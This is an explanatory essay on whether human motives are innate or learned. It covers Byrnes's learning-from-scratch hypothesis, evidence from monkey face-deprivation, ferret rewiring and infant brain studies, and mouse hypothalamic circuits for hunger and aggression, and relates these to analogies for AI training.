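# How much of human motivation is built in by genes and how much is learned from experience

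## What would it mean for a motive to be built in, and why does it matter for AI?

Human motivation is the set of wants, fears and satisfactions that lead people to act. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have argued since Darwin's time about how much of it people inherit and how much they learn. AI researchers have recently taken up the same question. Some compare training an AI model to the evolution of humans, while others compare it to the upbringing of one person. The choice between these comparisons depends partly on how much a person's genes determine before any learning begins.

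Most adult motives seem to draw on both genes and experience. The researcher Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. Much of that shame must depend on experience. No gene could describe that particular scientist, and the ideas of a scientist, a reputation and an embarrassing error all come from living in a particular kind of society. The painful feeling itself may depend less on experience, since people in very different cultures care about their standing. What gives people standing varies enormously, and Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, mentions money, technical skill and military success. Genes might produce the painful feeling directly, or they might give children an inclination to watch faces and listen to voices,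 from which they come to care about approval. Genes might also supply only a general ability to learn what brings food and comfort, and children would then learn that other people's goodwill brings them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he knows of no satisfactory account of how genes could make people care about social standing, though he is confident that they do. He finds it easy to imagine how genes could make a smell rewarding, because a smell is a chemical and the nose has a sensor for it, so the genome need only connect that sensor to the neurons that deliver reward. Social standing has no such sensor, and a large part of the brain has to work it out from scattered information.

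A motive is anything that inclines a person to seek or avoid something. It is an innate drive if genetically specified circuitry determines what triggers it. The standard example is hunger, which a shortage of energy in the body triggers whether or not the person knows that food supplies energy. Researchers also call an innate drive a primary reward. A reward signal is a signal in the brain that makes the behaviour or thought before it more or less likely to recur. Eating when hungry encourages whatever led to the food, and pain discourages whatever led to the pain. A learned value is something a person wants because of experience, such as money or a particular friend's company.

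A learned value can still trace back to an innate drive. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, claims that all human desires, including compassion and the love of justice, come "directly or indirectly" from innate rewards. "Indirectly" is broad enough to include both a person who wants justice because some brain circuit responds to other people's suffering and one who learned to want it through parental praise.

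### Three questions about one motive

Someone who asks whether the wish for approval is innate may be asking whether all normal humans develop it. Psychologists once answered such questions by listing instincts. William James counted about forty in humans in 1890, including an impulse to conceal love affairs. Other authors followed with lists that by 1921 ranged from two instincts to 110, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). This range suggests that they agreed little on what counted as an instinct.

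The same person may instead want to know why individuals differ, for example why one sister craves approval and the other hardly minds what people think. Geneticists study this using heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses two cases to show that heritability cannot measure how innate a trait is. In a population of clones, every trait has a heritability of zero because there are no genetic differences, yet a person's intelligence would not change from innate to acquired if they moved in among their own clones. And if a community gives all its children equal access to education, the heritability of IQ rises because one source of environmental difference has shrunk, even though nobody's IQ has become more innate.

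Another question is whether genes specify the content of a motive or only the machinery that learns it. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, made a similar distinction in 1891, when he reserved the word "instinct" for definite knowledge that an animal has without teaching or experience. He saw no evidence of such knowledge even in birds' nest-building, which he attributed to imitation and a modest power of reasoning. Modern authors add that content and machinery are separate matters. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* points out that a mind could have one general-purpose learning mechanism and still apply it to innate bodies of knowledge. A theorist can also hold that some mental traits have innate content while most do not.

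Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. Suppose that genes specified a liking for food and warmth but not for approval. Every infant depends on other people for food and warmth, so every child might learn to value their approval. The wish for approval would then be universal even though genes did not specify it. Its strength could even be heritable, if children differed genetically in how quickly they learn or how much they enjoy being fed. The argument about AI depends mainly on mechanism, but much of the available evidence concerns universality or individual differences, and drawing conclusions about mechanism from it takes further argument.

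### Present at birth, universal, heritable, unlearned

In 1991, the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings of "innate" in scientific use. Four matter most for motives, and a motive can be innate in any one of these senses without being innate in the other three.

Babies whose mothers ate anise during pregnancy are drawn to its smell in their first days. They have this taste at birth, but they acquired it in the womb, and whether a baby has it depends on the mother's diet. Nearly every adult wants to keep a hand out of a flame, but newborns don't have this wish, and people learn it from burns and warnings. Since almost everyone has it, there is hardly any variation for genetic differences to explain.

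A motive can be heritable without being built in, as the philosopher Ned Block's example of earrings shows. Where custom gives earrings only to women, wanting them is highly heritable, because nearly everyone who wants them has two X chromosomes and nearly everyone who does not has one. Yet people learn to want earrings from the custom. A trait can also arise without learning and still not be built in. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, survived an iron rod through the front of his brain and reportedly had several new personality traits afterward. He had not learned them, but he was not born with them either, and they were not part of his inheritance or of human nature.

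These are unusual cases, chosen to show that the properties can occur separately. Sexual desire is a more ordinary example. It is close to universal and much of it may need no teaching, yet it appears years after birth.

Bateson also complained that researchers establish one property and then assume another, for instance by finding that a trait is present at birth and concluding that the environment has little effect on it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (2012), calls a similar chain of inference highly unreliable, from "this trait is an adaptation" to "it is innate" to "it does not depend on learning". Scientific training seems to offer little protection against such mistakes. When Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave people descriptions of birdsong in 2013, scientists were as ready as laypeople to call a song innate based on a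 single feature, such as its being typical of the species or insensitive to the environment. The sample of scientists was fairly small, however, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Some philosophers would therefore drop the word "innate", while others have tried to repair it. Northcott and Piccinini propose in *Conceived This Way* that a trait is innate to the degree that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it, and acquired to the degree that outside factors do. On that view, hunger could be more innate than the wish for approval without either being wholly innate or wholly acquired. The definition of an innate drive given above is narrower, since it concerns only the circuitry that triggers a motive. It does not imply that this circuitry develops without help from the environment. Every trait needs both genes and an environment to develop, and learning itself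 requires genes to be active in the right cells at the right time.

Testing whether something is unlearned is difficult. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, relied on the deprivation experiment. A researcher raises a songbird out of earshot of its own species and listens to what it sings the following spring. They concluded that if the bird produces the normal song, the song is innate. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that the experiment shows only that the bird did not need the particular experience the researcher withheld. The bird has still had food, warmth and the sound of its own voice. Tinbergen came to agree, and the same objection applies to experiments on human newborns, who have already had nine months of experience in the womb.

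### The parts of the brain and the parts of a training run

Byrnes and Marblestone think that the cortex and striatum learn nearly all their useful content during life, directed by a hypothalamus and brainstem that genes specify in much more detail. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and people depend on it for detailed perception, language and planning. The striatum lies deeper, receives signals from most of the cortex, and helps to select actions and learn which ones lead to reward. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormone release, and it has a large part in sexual and parental behaviour. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord. It keeps the heart and lungs working, runs many reflexes, and contains most of the neurons that broadcast dopamine, a chemical central to reward signals.

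An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In random initialization, engineers set the weights to random numbers before training, so the network's first outputs are useless. The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as how accurately the network predicts the next word of a text. A learning rule, usually some form of gradient descent, changes each weight slightly in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

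Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the network learns to predict a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers or actions, a reward function scores each one, and the learning rule makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function may be a few lines of code that check a sum, or a second network that estimates what a human judge would prefer.

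Marblestone divides all this into three parts, which can also describe a brain: the architecture, which is the layout of the network before it has learned anything; the learning rule; and the training signal, which determines what the network learns to do. He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two but have explored the training signal much less.

### Two analogies and one inference

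The evolution analogy compares training a model to natural selection, and the trained model to the human brain that selection produced. Selection changed the brain over many generations, through the genome, and favoured whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Gradient descent changes a network over many steps and favours whatever improves the training objective. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes breaks the analogy into three parts before arguing against it. First, an automatic outer process searches for an inner algorithm. Second, the outer process does the real design work, and the engineers may not understand what it has built. Third, the finished inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a question without further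 generations of selection. People who use the analogy often point out that humans use contraception. Selection favoured reproduction, but humans ended up wanting sex and many other things, and a trained model might likewise end up wanting something other than its training objective.

The lifetime analogy compares training an AI to one person's learning from birth onward. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes people as being trained throughout their lives by reward signals and by errors in their predictions of what they will see and hear. On this view, a person who grew up among ancient hunter-gatherers and a person who grew up in a modern city are two training runs of much the same system on different data. In *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pierre Baldi compares parents' example and guidance to the later stages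 of training, in which a model learns from human demonstrations and ratings. The analogy suggests that we can learn more about AI from how children acquire their values than from the history of the species.

Byrnes compares a human to a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train and run the program, learning within a lifetime corresponds to the training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the finished player. Natural selection corresponds to the engineers, since it produced the genome.

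Whether that scheme fits depends on what the genome specifies. If the genome mainly supplies learning machinery and reward signals, it is more like training code than a trained model, since training code specifies an architecture, a learning rule and a reward function and leaves the weights to be learned. If genes also specify many motives in some detail, so that a newborn already has circuits for wanting particular things, then a newborn is more like a model that has been through much of its training, and childhood is more like the adjustments developers make near the end. The answer could also differ between parts of the brain, because genes could leave the cortex almost blank and still specify the hypothalamus cell by cell.

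## Which parts of the brain start without useful content?

Byrnes has worked out in detail the possibility that the cortex starts almost blank while the hypothalamus does not. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, last revised January 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. A region learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the organism than random ones, and become useful only through learning during the organism's life. A neural network with random weights and a blank flash drive both fit this definition. Byrnes's example for neuroscientists is the hippocampus, a region on the inner edge of the cortex that people need for forming new memories. The ability to recall memories is very useful to an animal, but only after it has formed some. He thinks that the rest of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum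 (a large structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement) are also memory systems, though much more elaborate ones.

The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%. Byrnes defines the cortex and striatum broadly enough to include most of the amygdala, a region heavily involved in fear. He calls these regions and the cerebellum the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, and thinks it is useful from birth. He originally put the learning share at 96%. He lowered it in 2024 because he had decided that part of the pallidum, a region next to the striatum, is really an extension of the brainstem, and that the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, does more than help the cortex learn. He still expects minor exceptions, such as a small cluster of cells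 in the cortex that produces some useful behaviour without learning it.

These percentages reveal little about how many motives are innate. A small region could determine what a much larger one learns to want.

### What the hypothesis leaves to genes

The cortex can learn from scratch without being a blank slate. Byrnes thinks genes specify the rules by which its connections change, the rules for turning inputs into outputs, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age. All of this could be very complicated. A cortex with 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch, as long as none of those places did anything useful before it had learned.

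The hypothesis doesn't favour nurture over nature either. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The young bird tries out sounds, the brainstem rewards the better ones, and the learning regions gradually learn to produce the song. Every bird of the species might end up with the same song without hearing another bird. A biologist who raised one in isolation would call the song innate, though the bird had learned it by trial and error. The example is partly real, since some dopamine neurons in songbirds send the brain's song system what look like rewards for good singing. Byrnes doesn't know how the bird's brain judges the singing.

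Not every lasting change in the brain counts as learning from scratch. When a mouse wins fights, a circuit in its hypothalamus changes and makes it more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, since experience changes a number whose purpose genes have already fixed. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that directs the eyes, keeps its map of sights lined up with its map of sounds, and can realign them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this might take as few as eight adjustable numbers. A learning region may have millions, and each gets its particular meaning only through experience.

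### Byrnes's four arguments

Byrnes gives most weight to how much the hypothesis has helped him explain. For years he has assumed it is true and tried to account for facts of psychology and neuroscience on that basis. Under this assumption, the cortex must learn anything useful it does, so there must be a signal that teaches it and a source for that signal. He expected a false assumption to lead quickly to dead ends, and he reports that this one has not. This should persuade other people less than it persuades him, because he judges for himself whether his explanations succeed. Also, when an explanation needs a particular reward signal, he can suppose that the brainstem supplies it, because researchers have mapped so little of the brainstem in detail. The argument will become stronger if experimenters find the signals he predicts.

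His second argument concerns newborns, whose useful behaviour must all come from the brainstem and hypothalamus if the learning regions are useless at first. Morton and Johnson concluded in 1991 that newborns' perception and movement are controlled mainly by regions below the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and acquires it slowly over the first year and beyond. They also think developmental psychologists have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

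Byrnes warns that this evidence is difficult to use. Some reported newborn abilities may not exist. Two respected books state as fact that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Other abilities may be learned, since a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and learning can begin in the womb. Even if Blumberg and Adolph are right that the cortex cannot yet move the limbs, it might still contain innate knowledge, such as what a face looks like, or a preference that has no effect until puberty.

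Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Byrnes accepts it with qualifications. The cortex has three layers of cells in some places and six or more in others, and one study distinguished 180 areas. But three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer cortex, which would be surprising if the two ran unrelated algorithms. A single learning algorithm could handle vision, language and planning because each area receives different inputs and teaching signals. Engineers likewise train the same type of network, the transformer, to produce text, images or robot movements.

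The cortex could in principle be uniform without learning from scratch, although Byrnes cannot see how. Two transformers, one trained on text and the other on images, may have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. The areas of a uniform cortex could differ in the same way from the start if genes could set the strengths of their connections. Uniformity therefore supports the hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch only if there is some reason to think that genes cannot do this.

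Byrnes thinks granule cells are one reason some parts of the brain start without useful content. An adult has about 50 billion of these tiny neurons in the cerebellum, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They also occur in the hippocampus and in an input layer of many areas of the cortex. Neuroscientists think that granule cells mix incoming signals in many combinations, so that similar situations produce clearly different patterns of activity. Cells further along can then learn which combinations matter. Byrnes thinks that chance decides which nearby inputs each granule cell connects to. The genome seems too small to specify each connection, and fruit flies with identical genes differ in the wiring of the corresponding cells. Where the mixing is random, the meaning of any one granule cell's signal varies from animal to animal, so genes can't give the next cells useful connections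 in advance, even if that would help the animal.

This argument is more decisive than the other three where it applies, but it may not apply to most of the cortex. A commenter on Byrnes's post accepted it for the cerebellum and the fruit fly but objected to extending it further. Sensory areas of the cortex contain maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to similar things. If the cells in a cluster carry nearly the same signal, it hardly matters which of them the next neuron connects to, so natural selection could build innate circuits on top of the map. The commenter added that even animals that have never seen anything, because experimenters kept their eyelids shut, have neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles.

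One possible answer is that these animals had already learned something. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and Byrnes suggests that they could serve as artificial training data. Blocking the waves substantially disrupts the visual cortex, which fits his suggestion. But the suggestion also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because most of the developing brain is spontaneously active and a defender could attribute almost any early ability to that kind of training. This defence is plausible for detecting edges, which a moving wave resembles, but would be much less plausible for recognising the shape of a snake.

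### Many copies or many kinds of cell

Cell types provide another kind of evidence. Researchers can now classify a brain cell by which of its genes are active, and in 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain based on this method. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews the atlases and reports that the greatest variety of cell types lies deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many neuroscientists had expected it in the cortex, which Richard Masland once estimated might contain as many as 1,000 types. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum largely repeat the same few types with modest local variations, while most of the small clusters that make up the hypothalamus and brainstem have cell types of their own.

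Chen and Macosko describe the difference with two power laws. The number of cell types in a region grows roughly in proportion to N^b, where N is the number of neurons. The exponent b is less than 1 in the learning regions and greater than 1 in the steering regions. If b were 0.5, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have only 10 times as many cell types. If b were 1.2, it would have roughly 250 times as many.

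Their explanation is that the two kinds of region have different jobs. A region that learns can store more if it has more copies of the same units, just as engineers improve a neural network by adding weights without redesigning it. The cortex of human ancestors doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in about six million years, mainly by producing more cells of existing kinds. An innate reflex or drive instead needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence, timed to fit the animal's breathing, and no other behaviour has quite the same requirements.

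This is only indirect evidence about innate content, because the atlases record which genes are active in each cell, while what a circuit can do depends largely on its connections. The units of an artificial network are all alike even after training, when the network is full of learned content. We would therefore expect a cortex that learns from scratch to have few cell types, but a cortex with useful connections at birth could also have few. Variety is somewhat better evidence of innate function, because individual cell types in the retina have often turned out to perform specific computations. Even so, much of the variety in the brainstem may serve functions such as breathing and swallowing rather than motives.

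The review is not independent support for Byrnes's interpretation either, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. The atlases, however, did not depend on his ideas.

### What would refute learning from scratch

Refuting the hypothesis would require finding circuits in the cortex, striatum or cerebellum that do something specific and useful before the animal could have learned it. Suppose a young monkey fled from the first snake it ever saw, and another monkey with damage to one area of the cortex did not, although it could see and run normally. If the damaged area turned out to contain the snake detector, that would be an exception to the hypothesis. Byrnes allows for a few exceptions, but similar discoveries in several areas would refute the general claim.

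Many findings that seem to show innate knowledge don't establish it. The hypothesis already assumes that genes specify the brain's wiring plan, and that plan may be why an area appears in the same place, or has the same long-distance connections, in every individual.

Rewiring experiments test whether an area's abilities depend on the input it receives. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group damaged the superior colliculus, where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the pathway that carries sound to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, according to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, a review of such surgery, so visual signals reached the auditory cortex. In 2000 von Melchner, Pallas and Sur trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets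 still responded to lights as lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay in the thalamus, but could no longer do so after the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

*Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) warns against concluding that the auditory cortex had become visual cortex. The ferrets only had to detect a light, and auditory cortex already detects sounds. The task did not require the area to work out the angles of edges, as visual cortex does. This is a fair objection to the idea that the area switched function, but it does little to weaken Byrnes's view that each area applies general machinery to whatever input arrives. The support for his view is still limited. The auditory cortex may have had innate content about sound that the task did not involve. Ordinary ferrets also have some visual input to the auditory cortex, which *Visual influences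 on ferret auditory cortex* set out to measure, so the surgery may partly have strengthened an existing route.

### Faces that monkeys never saw and blind people touched

Adult monkeys and humans have face patches, small areas of visual cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Many researchers thought these patches were innate, because they lie in much the same places in every individual and because faces matter so much to social animals. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues tested this by raising three macaques without letting them see faces (*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, 2017). The staff wore welders' masks whenever they fed or played with the infants, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The infants had toys and daily company, and later joined ordinary social groups without difficulty.

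The researchers compared the face-deprived monkeys with four normally raised macaques, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The same laboratory had found in *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (2017) that face patches emerge over the first five or six months in normal macaques. By 200 days the normal monkeys had four or five face patches. The face-deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent face responses or none, yet they had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. Their hand areas were on average about 50% larger than those of the normal monkeys. In pictures with both hands and faces, the face-deprived monkeys looked longer at the hands, while the normal monkeys preferred the faces.

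Arcaro and colleagues conclude that genes supply a map of the visual field, which they had already found in newborn monkeys, and that face patches develop on this map through experience. Monkeys learn to look straight at whatever matters in their surroundings. For most monkeys that includes faces, so the part of the map that handles the centre of gaze repeatedly receives images of faces, and neurons there come to specialise in them. This would explain why face patches form in the same places in every normal monkey without an innate template of a face.

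Face patches could still be innate if they existed at birth and withered from disuse. Nobody has found them in newborn monkeys, but the researchers consider this possibility almost impossible to rule out. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) adds that the deprived monkeys' face areas never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys began seeing faces, so there may be a limited period in which the patches can form. The behavioural result is less secure than the brain scans. The team did not test the deprived monkeys with pictures of faces before they were 90 days old, so a preference present at birth could have faded by then. It is also unclear how well such monkeys can recognise faces. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) says that the face-deprived monkeys in an earlier study by Sugita could tell faces apart, but Arcaro and colleagues point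 out that Sugita's result for those animals was not statistically significant.

Research on blind people at first appears to contradict the monkey experiment. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) studied the fusiform face area, a human face patch on the underside of the brain. During an fMRI scan, people felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes one after another on a turntable. Touching a face activated the same area in 15 people blind from birth as in sighted people, and about as strongly.

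MIT News describes two further tests from the study. The area did not respond more to spheres and eggs than to cubes, so curvature cannot explain why it responds more to faces. The researchers then trained a computer model on sighted people to predict the location of the face response from how each area's activity rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. The model also worked for the blind participants. Nancy Kanwisher, the senior researcher, suggests that connections present at birth help to determine where the face area develops. The face response in blind participants counts against the centre-of-gaze explanation, at least for humans, because these people have never looked at a face.

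But the blind participants did have experience of faces. They all have faces, have presumably touched other people's, and have heard thousands of voices. The experiment therefore shows that the area can develop without sight, but not that it can develop without learning. Learning clearly contributed when Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, taught adults blind from birth to recognise faces from sounds that encode images. After training, the adults' fusiform area also responded more to faces than to other things they heard this way. The results from both the blind participants and the monkeys are consistent with an innate wiring plan that directs face information to one location, followed by learning about faces there. Byrnes would also predict this.

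### Two-month-old infants and brain tissue in a dish

Better infant research has shortened the estimated time available for that learning. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024) found a selective response to faces near the location of the adult fusiform face area even in its youngest participants, although researchers had long believed that such responses emerge only late in the first year. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026), O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues scanned more than 100 awake two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts. Two pictures from the same category produced more similar brain activity than two from different categories. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) found areas that respond selectively to scenes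 in infants under five months old and in infants who could not yet crawl.

These results show that the visual cortex is organised early in the first year, which Byrnes does not dispute. A two-month-old has been awake for perhaps two million seconds, and the infants' brain activity resembled that of artificial networks that had learned to classify images, so visual experience can teach categories of this kind. According to the scene study, a few weeks of passive looking may be enough. Learning this quickly from blurry infant vision suggests that the cortex has an architecture well suited to the task. Studies of newborns can test whether it also has useful connections from the beginning.

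Even a response to faces on the first day of life could have more than one explanation. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) describes units that respond selectively to faces in networks whose weights are still random. With enough units, some will respond by chance to almost any given broad category. These units help an organism only if another circuit connects to them in particular, and if they arise by chance, genes cannot specify which units they will be.

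Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. They have no eyes, ears or body, so researchers can use them to study neurons that have had no sensory experience. Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues reported in 2025 that neurons in human and mouse organoids fire in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds, and that some of the neurons fire in a consistent order from one burst to the next. In an earlier version of the work, these consistent neurons made up an average of 28% of the total across eight human organoids. Slices of newborn mouse cortex had similar sequences, but flat cultures of separated neurons, which lack the normal layout of the tissue, did not.

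The data show that developing tissue organises itself well enough to produce repeatable patterns, and the flat cultures show that a random tangle of neurons isn't enough to do this. But nothing connects any of the sequences to a place, an object or an action, so the data don't fully support the suggestion in the university's announcement (UC Santa Cruz, 2025) that the brain is “preconfigured with instructions about how to navigate and interact with the world”. The researchers compare the sequences to ones that exist in the hippocampus of young rodents before the animals have explored, some of which the brain later uses to represent new places. There, too, genes seem to provide the patterns and experience seems to give them meaning.

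### Evolved modules and a pretrained cortex

Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Steven Pinker and many other evolutionary psychologists would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. They think the mind consists largely of evolved modules, mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular problems, such as choosing a mate or noticing cheats, and that have assumptions about those problems built in. They argue, in part, that experience alone can't teach everything people and animals need to know. People can't learn by trial and error which partner will lead to the most grandchildren, because the result comes decades too late. An animal that has to learn about predators from experience may be killed the first time it meets one. And the world contains so many possible patterns that a learner without expectations might never find the ones that matter.

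Byrnes agrees that selection must have supplied answers to such problems, but he locates them in the Steering Subsystem. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run, without needing the cortex. He is enthusiastic about evolutionary psychology as a subject but thinks its current practitioners use a mistaken framework. For a simple danger, the two sides disagree only about anatomy, and either could be right about how many innate motives people have. The disagreement matters more when a motive depends on understanding. Noticing a cheat requires some grasp of who promised what, and if the cortex has to learn that, genes can build in an aversion to cheats only through some simpler cue.

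Another view is that evolution has pretrained the cortex, so that it starts with useful weights which experience then adjusts. The commenter on Byrnes's post made a good case for this. Every environment has edges in it, so there seems to be no reason for evolution to leave each animal to learn them from scratch. A young animal also has a lot to learn in a short time, and may need any head start it can get. The commenter gave the example of image recognition in AI, where randomly initialized networks did poorly until engineers built in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Byrnes replied that these improved networks still begin with random weights, so they are an example of innate architecture, not innate content.

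The commenter also doubted that "random initialization" means anything in a brain, where cells are still migrating and forming connections during the earliest learning. Byrnes proposed asking whether a program that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, could start from random weights. The commenter thought it could, but suspected that real brains take shortcuts. Given the evidence from animals that have never seen, some pretraining of the visual cortex is quite possible, which would make the strict version of the hypothesis false. It would matter less for motivation, because being able to detect something, such as an edge, does not make an animal want it.

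The ferret, monkey, blind and infant studies provide little evidence about wanting, because they all concern sensory areas of the cortex. None of them tested the striatum, which is involved in learning from reward. The evidence that the striatum learns from scratch is mainly its repeated cell types and its development from a single embryonic structure. Byrnes could not find a review of whether the whole striatum runs one algorithm, and he suspects he was the first to write the phrase "striatal uniformity".

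## How do the hypothalamus and brainstem produce hunger, mating, aggression and parenting?

The best evidence about what an animal wants comes from studies of small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, nearly all of it from mice. Neuroscientists can identify one type of neuron by a gene active in it and use a virus to give only those cells a light-sensitive protein. Light from an optical fibre then makes the cells fire, a technique called optogenetics. Other proteins let researchers silence the cells, kill them, or make them glow when active. The evidence that a group of cells drives a behaviour is strong when switching the cells on produces the behaviour, switching them off reduces it, and they become active naturally when the animal is about to do it.

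### Hunger

AgRP neurons, at the bottom of the hypothalamus, increase eating. They respond to the body's energy supply through hormones in the blood. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, which excites them, and fat tissue releases leptin, which inhibits them. Neighbouring POMC neurons reduce eating.

Switching on only 800 AgRP neurons with light makes a mouse eat voraciously within minutes, according to *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011). The effect was stronger when more of the cells responded to the light and when the light flashed faster or for longer. The mice ate rather than drank. In other experiments, mice stopped eating when researchers silenced or killed the cells. "Without training" means that the mice needed no earlier experience of the light. They had been eating all their lives, so the experiment can't show how much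 they had already learned about finding and recognising food.

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded AgRP neurons in freely moving mice and found that their activity fell as soon as a hungry mouse noticed food. Researchers had assumed that it fell slowly, in response to changes in the blood as an animal filled up. In mice that had fasted overnight, 96% of the fall happened before the first bite. A rubber stopper the size of a food pellet had almost no effect, and a real pellet had almost none if the mouse had already eaten. Peanut butter quieted the cells even in well-fed mice. It also quieted them, though less strongly, when it was in a container that let the mice smell it but not reach it.

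Some of this response may be innate. The mice had never encountered chocolate, yet their AgRP neurons responded to it the first time, and Chen and colleagues conclude that mice can identify it as food without experience. But adult mice have eaten other foods, starting with their mother's milk, and may have generalised from those. Learning certainly contributes, since the response was more than twice as fast by the fourth trial.

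The recordings also created a puzzle, because cells that go quiet before a meal seem unable to drive eating. One answer is that hunger works by being unpleasant. Betley and colleagues reported in 2015 that mice came to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while researchers used light to activate their AgRP neurons. Hungry mice came to prefer flavours they had tasted while researchers silenced the cells. On this account, the cells' activity is an unpleasant teaching signal, and the animal learns to do whatever stops it.

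*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Researchers stimulated the cells with light before any food was available, then turned the light off. When food arrived, the mice ate intensely for tens of minutes, and the earlier stimulation gave them a lasting preference for what they ate. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes this delayed effect to neuropeptide Y, a chemical whose effects outlast the activity of the cells that release it.

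Both findings could be right. Hunger may be unpleasant when there is nothing to eat and may also make food more rewarding once it arrives. Either effect changes what a mouse chooses but doesn't specify how to get food, so the mouse can use what it has learned about where food is.

Hunger also depends on cells other than AgRP neurons. Food smells excite cells in the septum, a region outside the hypothalamus, and *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* links this response to a smaller meal afterward. Drugs that imitate gut hormones, as the newer weight-loss injections do, quiet AgRP neurons in mice. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, switching these neurons back on with light restored only part of the lost appetite, which suggests that the drugs also act elsewhere.

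### Fighting and mating

Male mice usually attack a male that enters their cage, but rarely attack a female. In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011), Lin, Boyle and colleagues used light to stimulate the VMHvl, the lower outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, in male mice. Eleven of 16 males attacked a female or a castrated male within about five seconds of the light coming on. Two of eight attacked a motionless inflated glove, and six of the eight attacked it when it moved. The light had little visible effect when nothing else was in the cage, which suggests that the cells produce a readiness to attack rather than simply triggering the movements of biting.

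The researchers also gave some males a protein that let a drug silence these cells. After taking the drug, a quarter of the males did not attack at all, and the group as a whole took longer to attack and fought for less time. Eight days later, their aggression had returned. Males can also seek out the chance to attack, and experimenters have trained male mice to perform a task to get it.

Under natural conditions, the VMHvl depends heavily on smell. Many of its cells respond to an intruder before the two mice touch. Signals about the other animal's sex pass from the medial amygdala to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small region just in front of the hypothalamus, and from there to separate areas for mating and aggression. *Transformations of neural representations*, from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, reports that different cells in the bed nucleus respond to males and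 females. Earlier work had shown that males need some cells in this nucleus both to mount and to attack.

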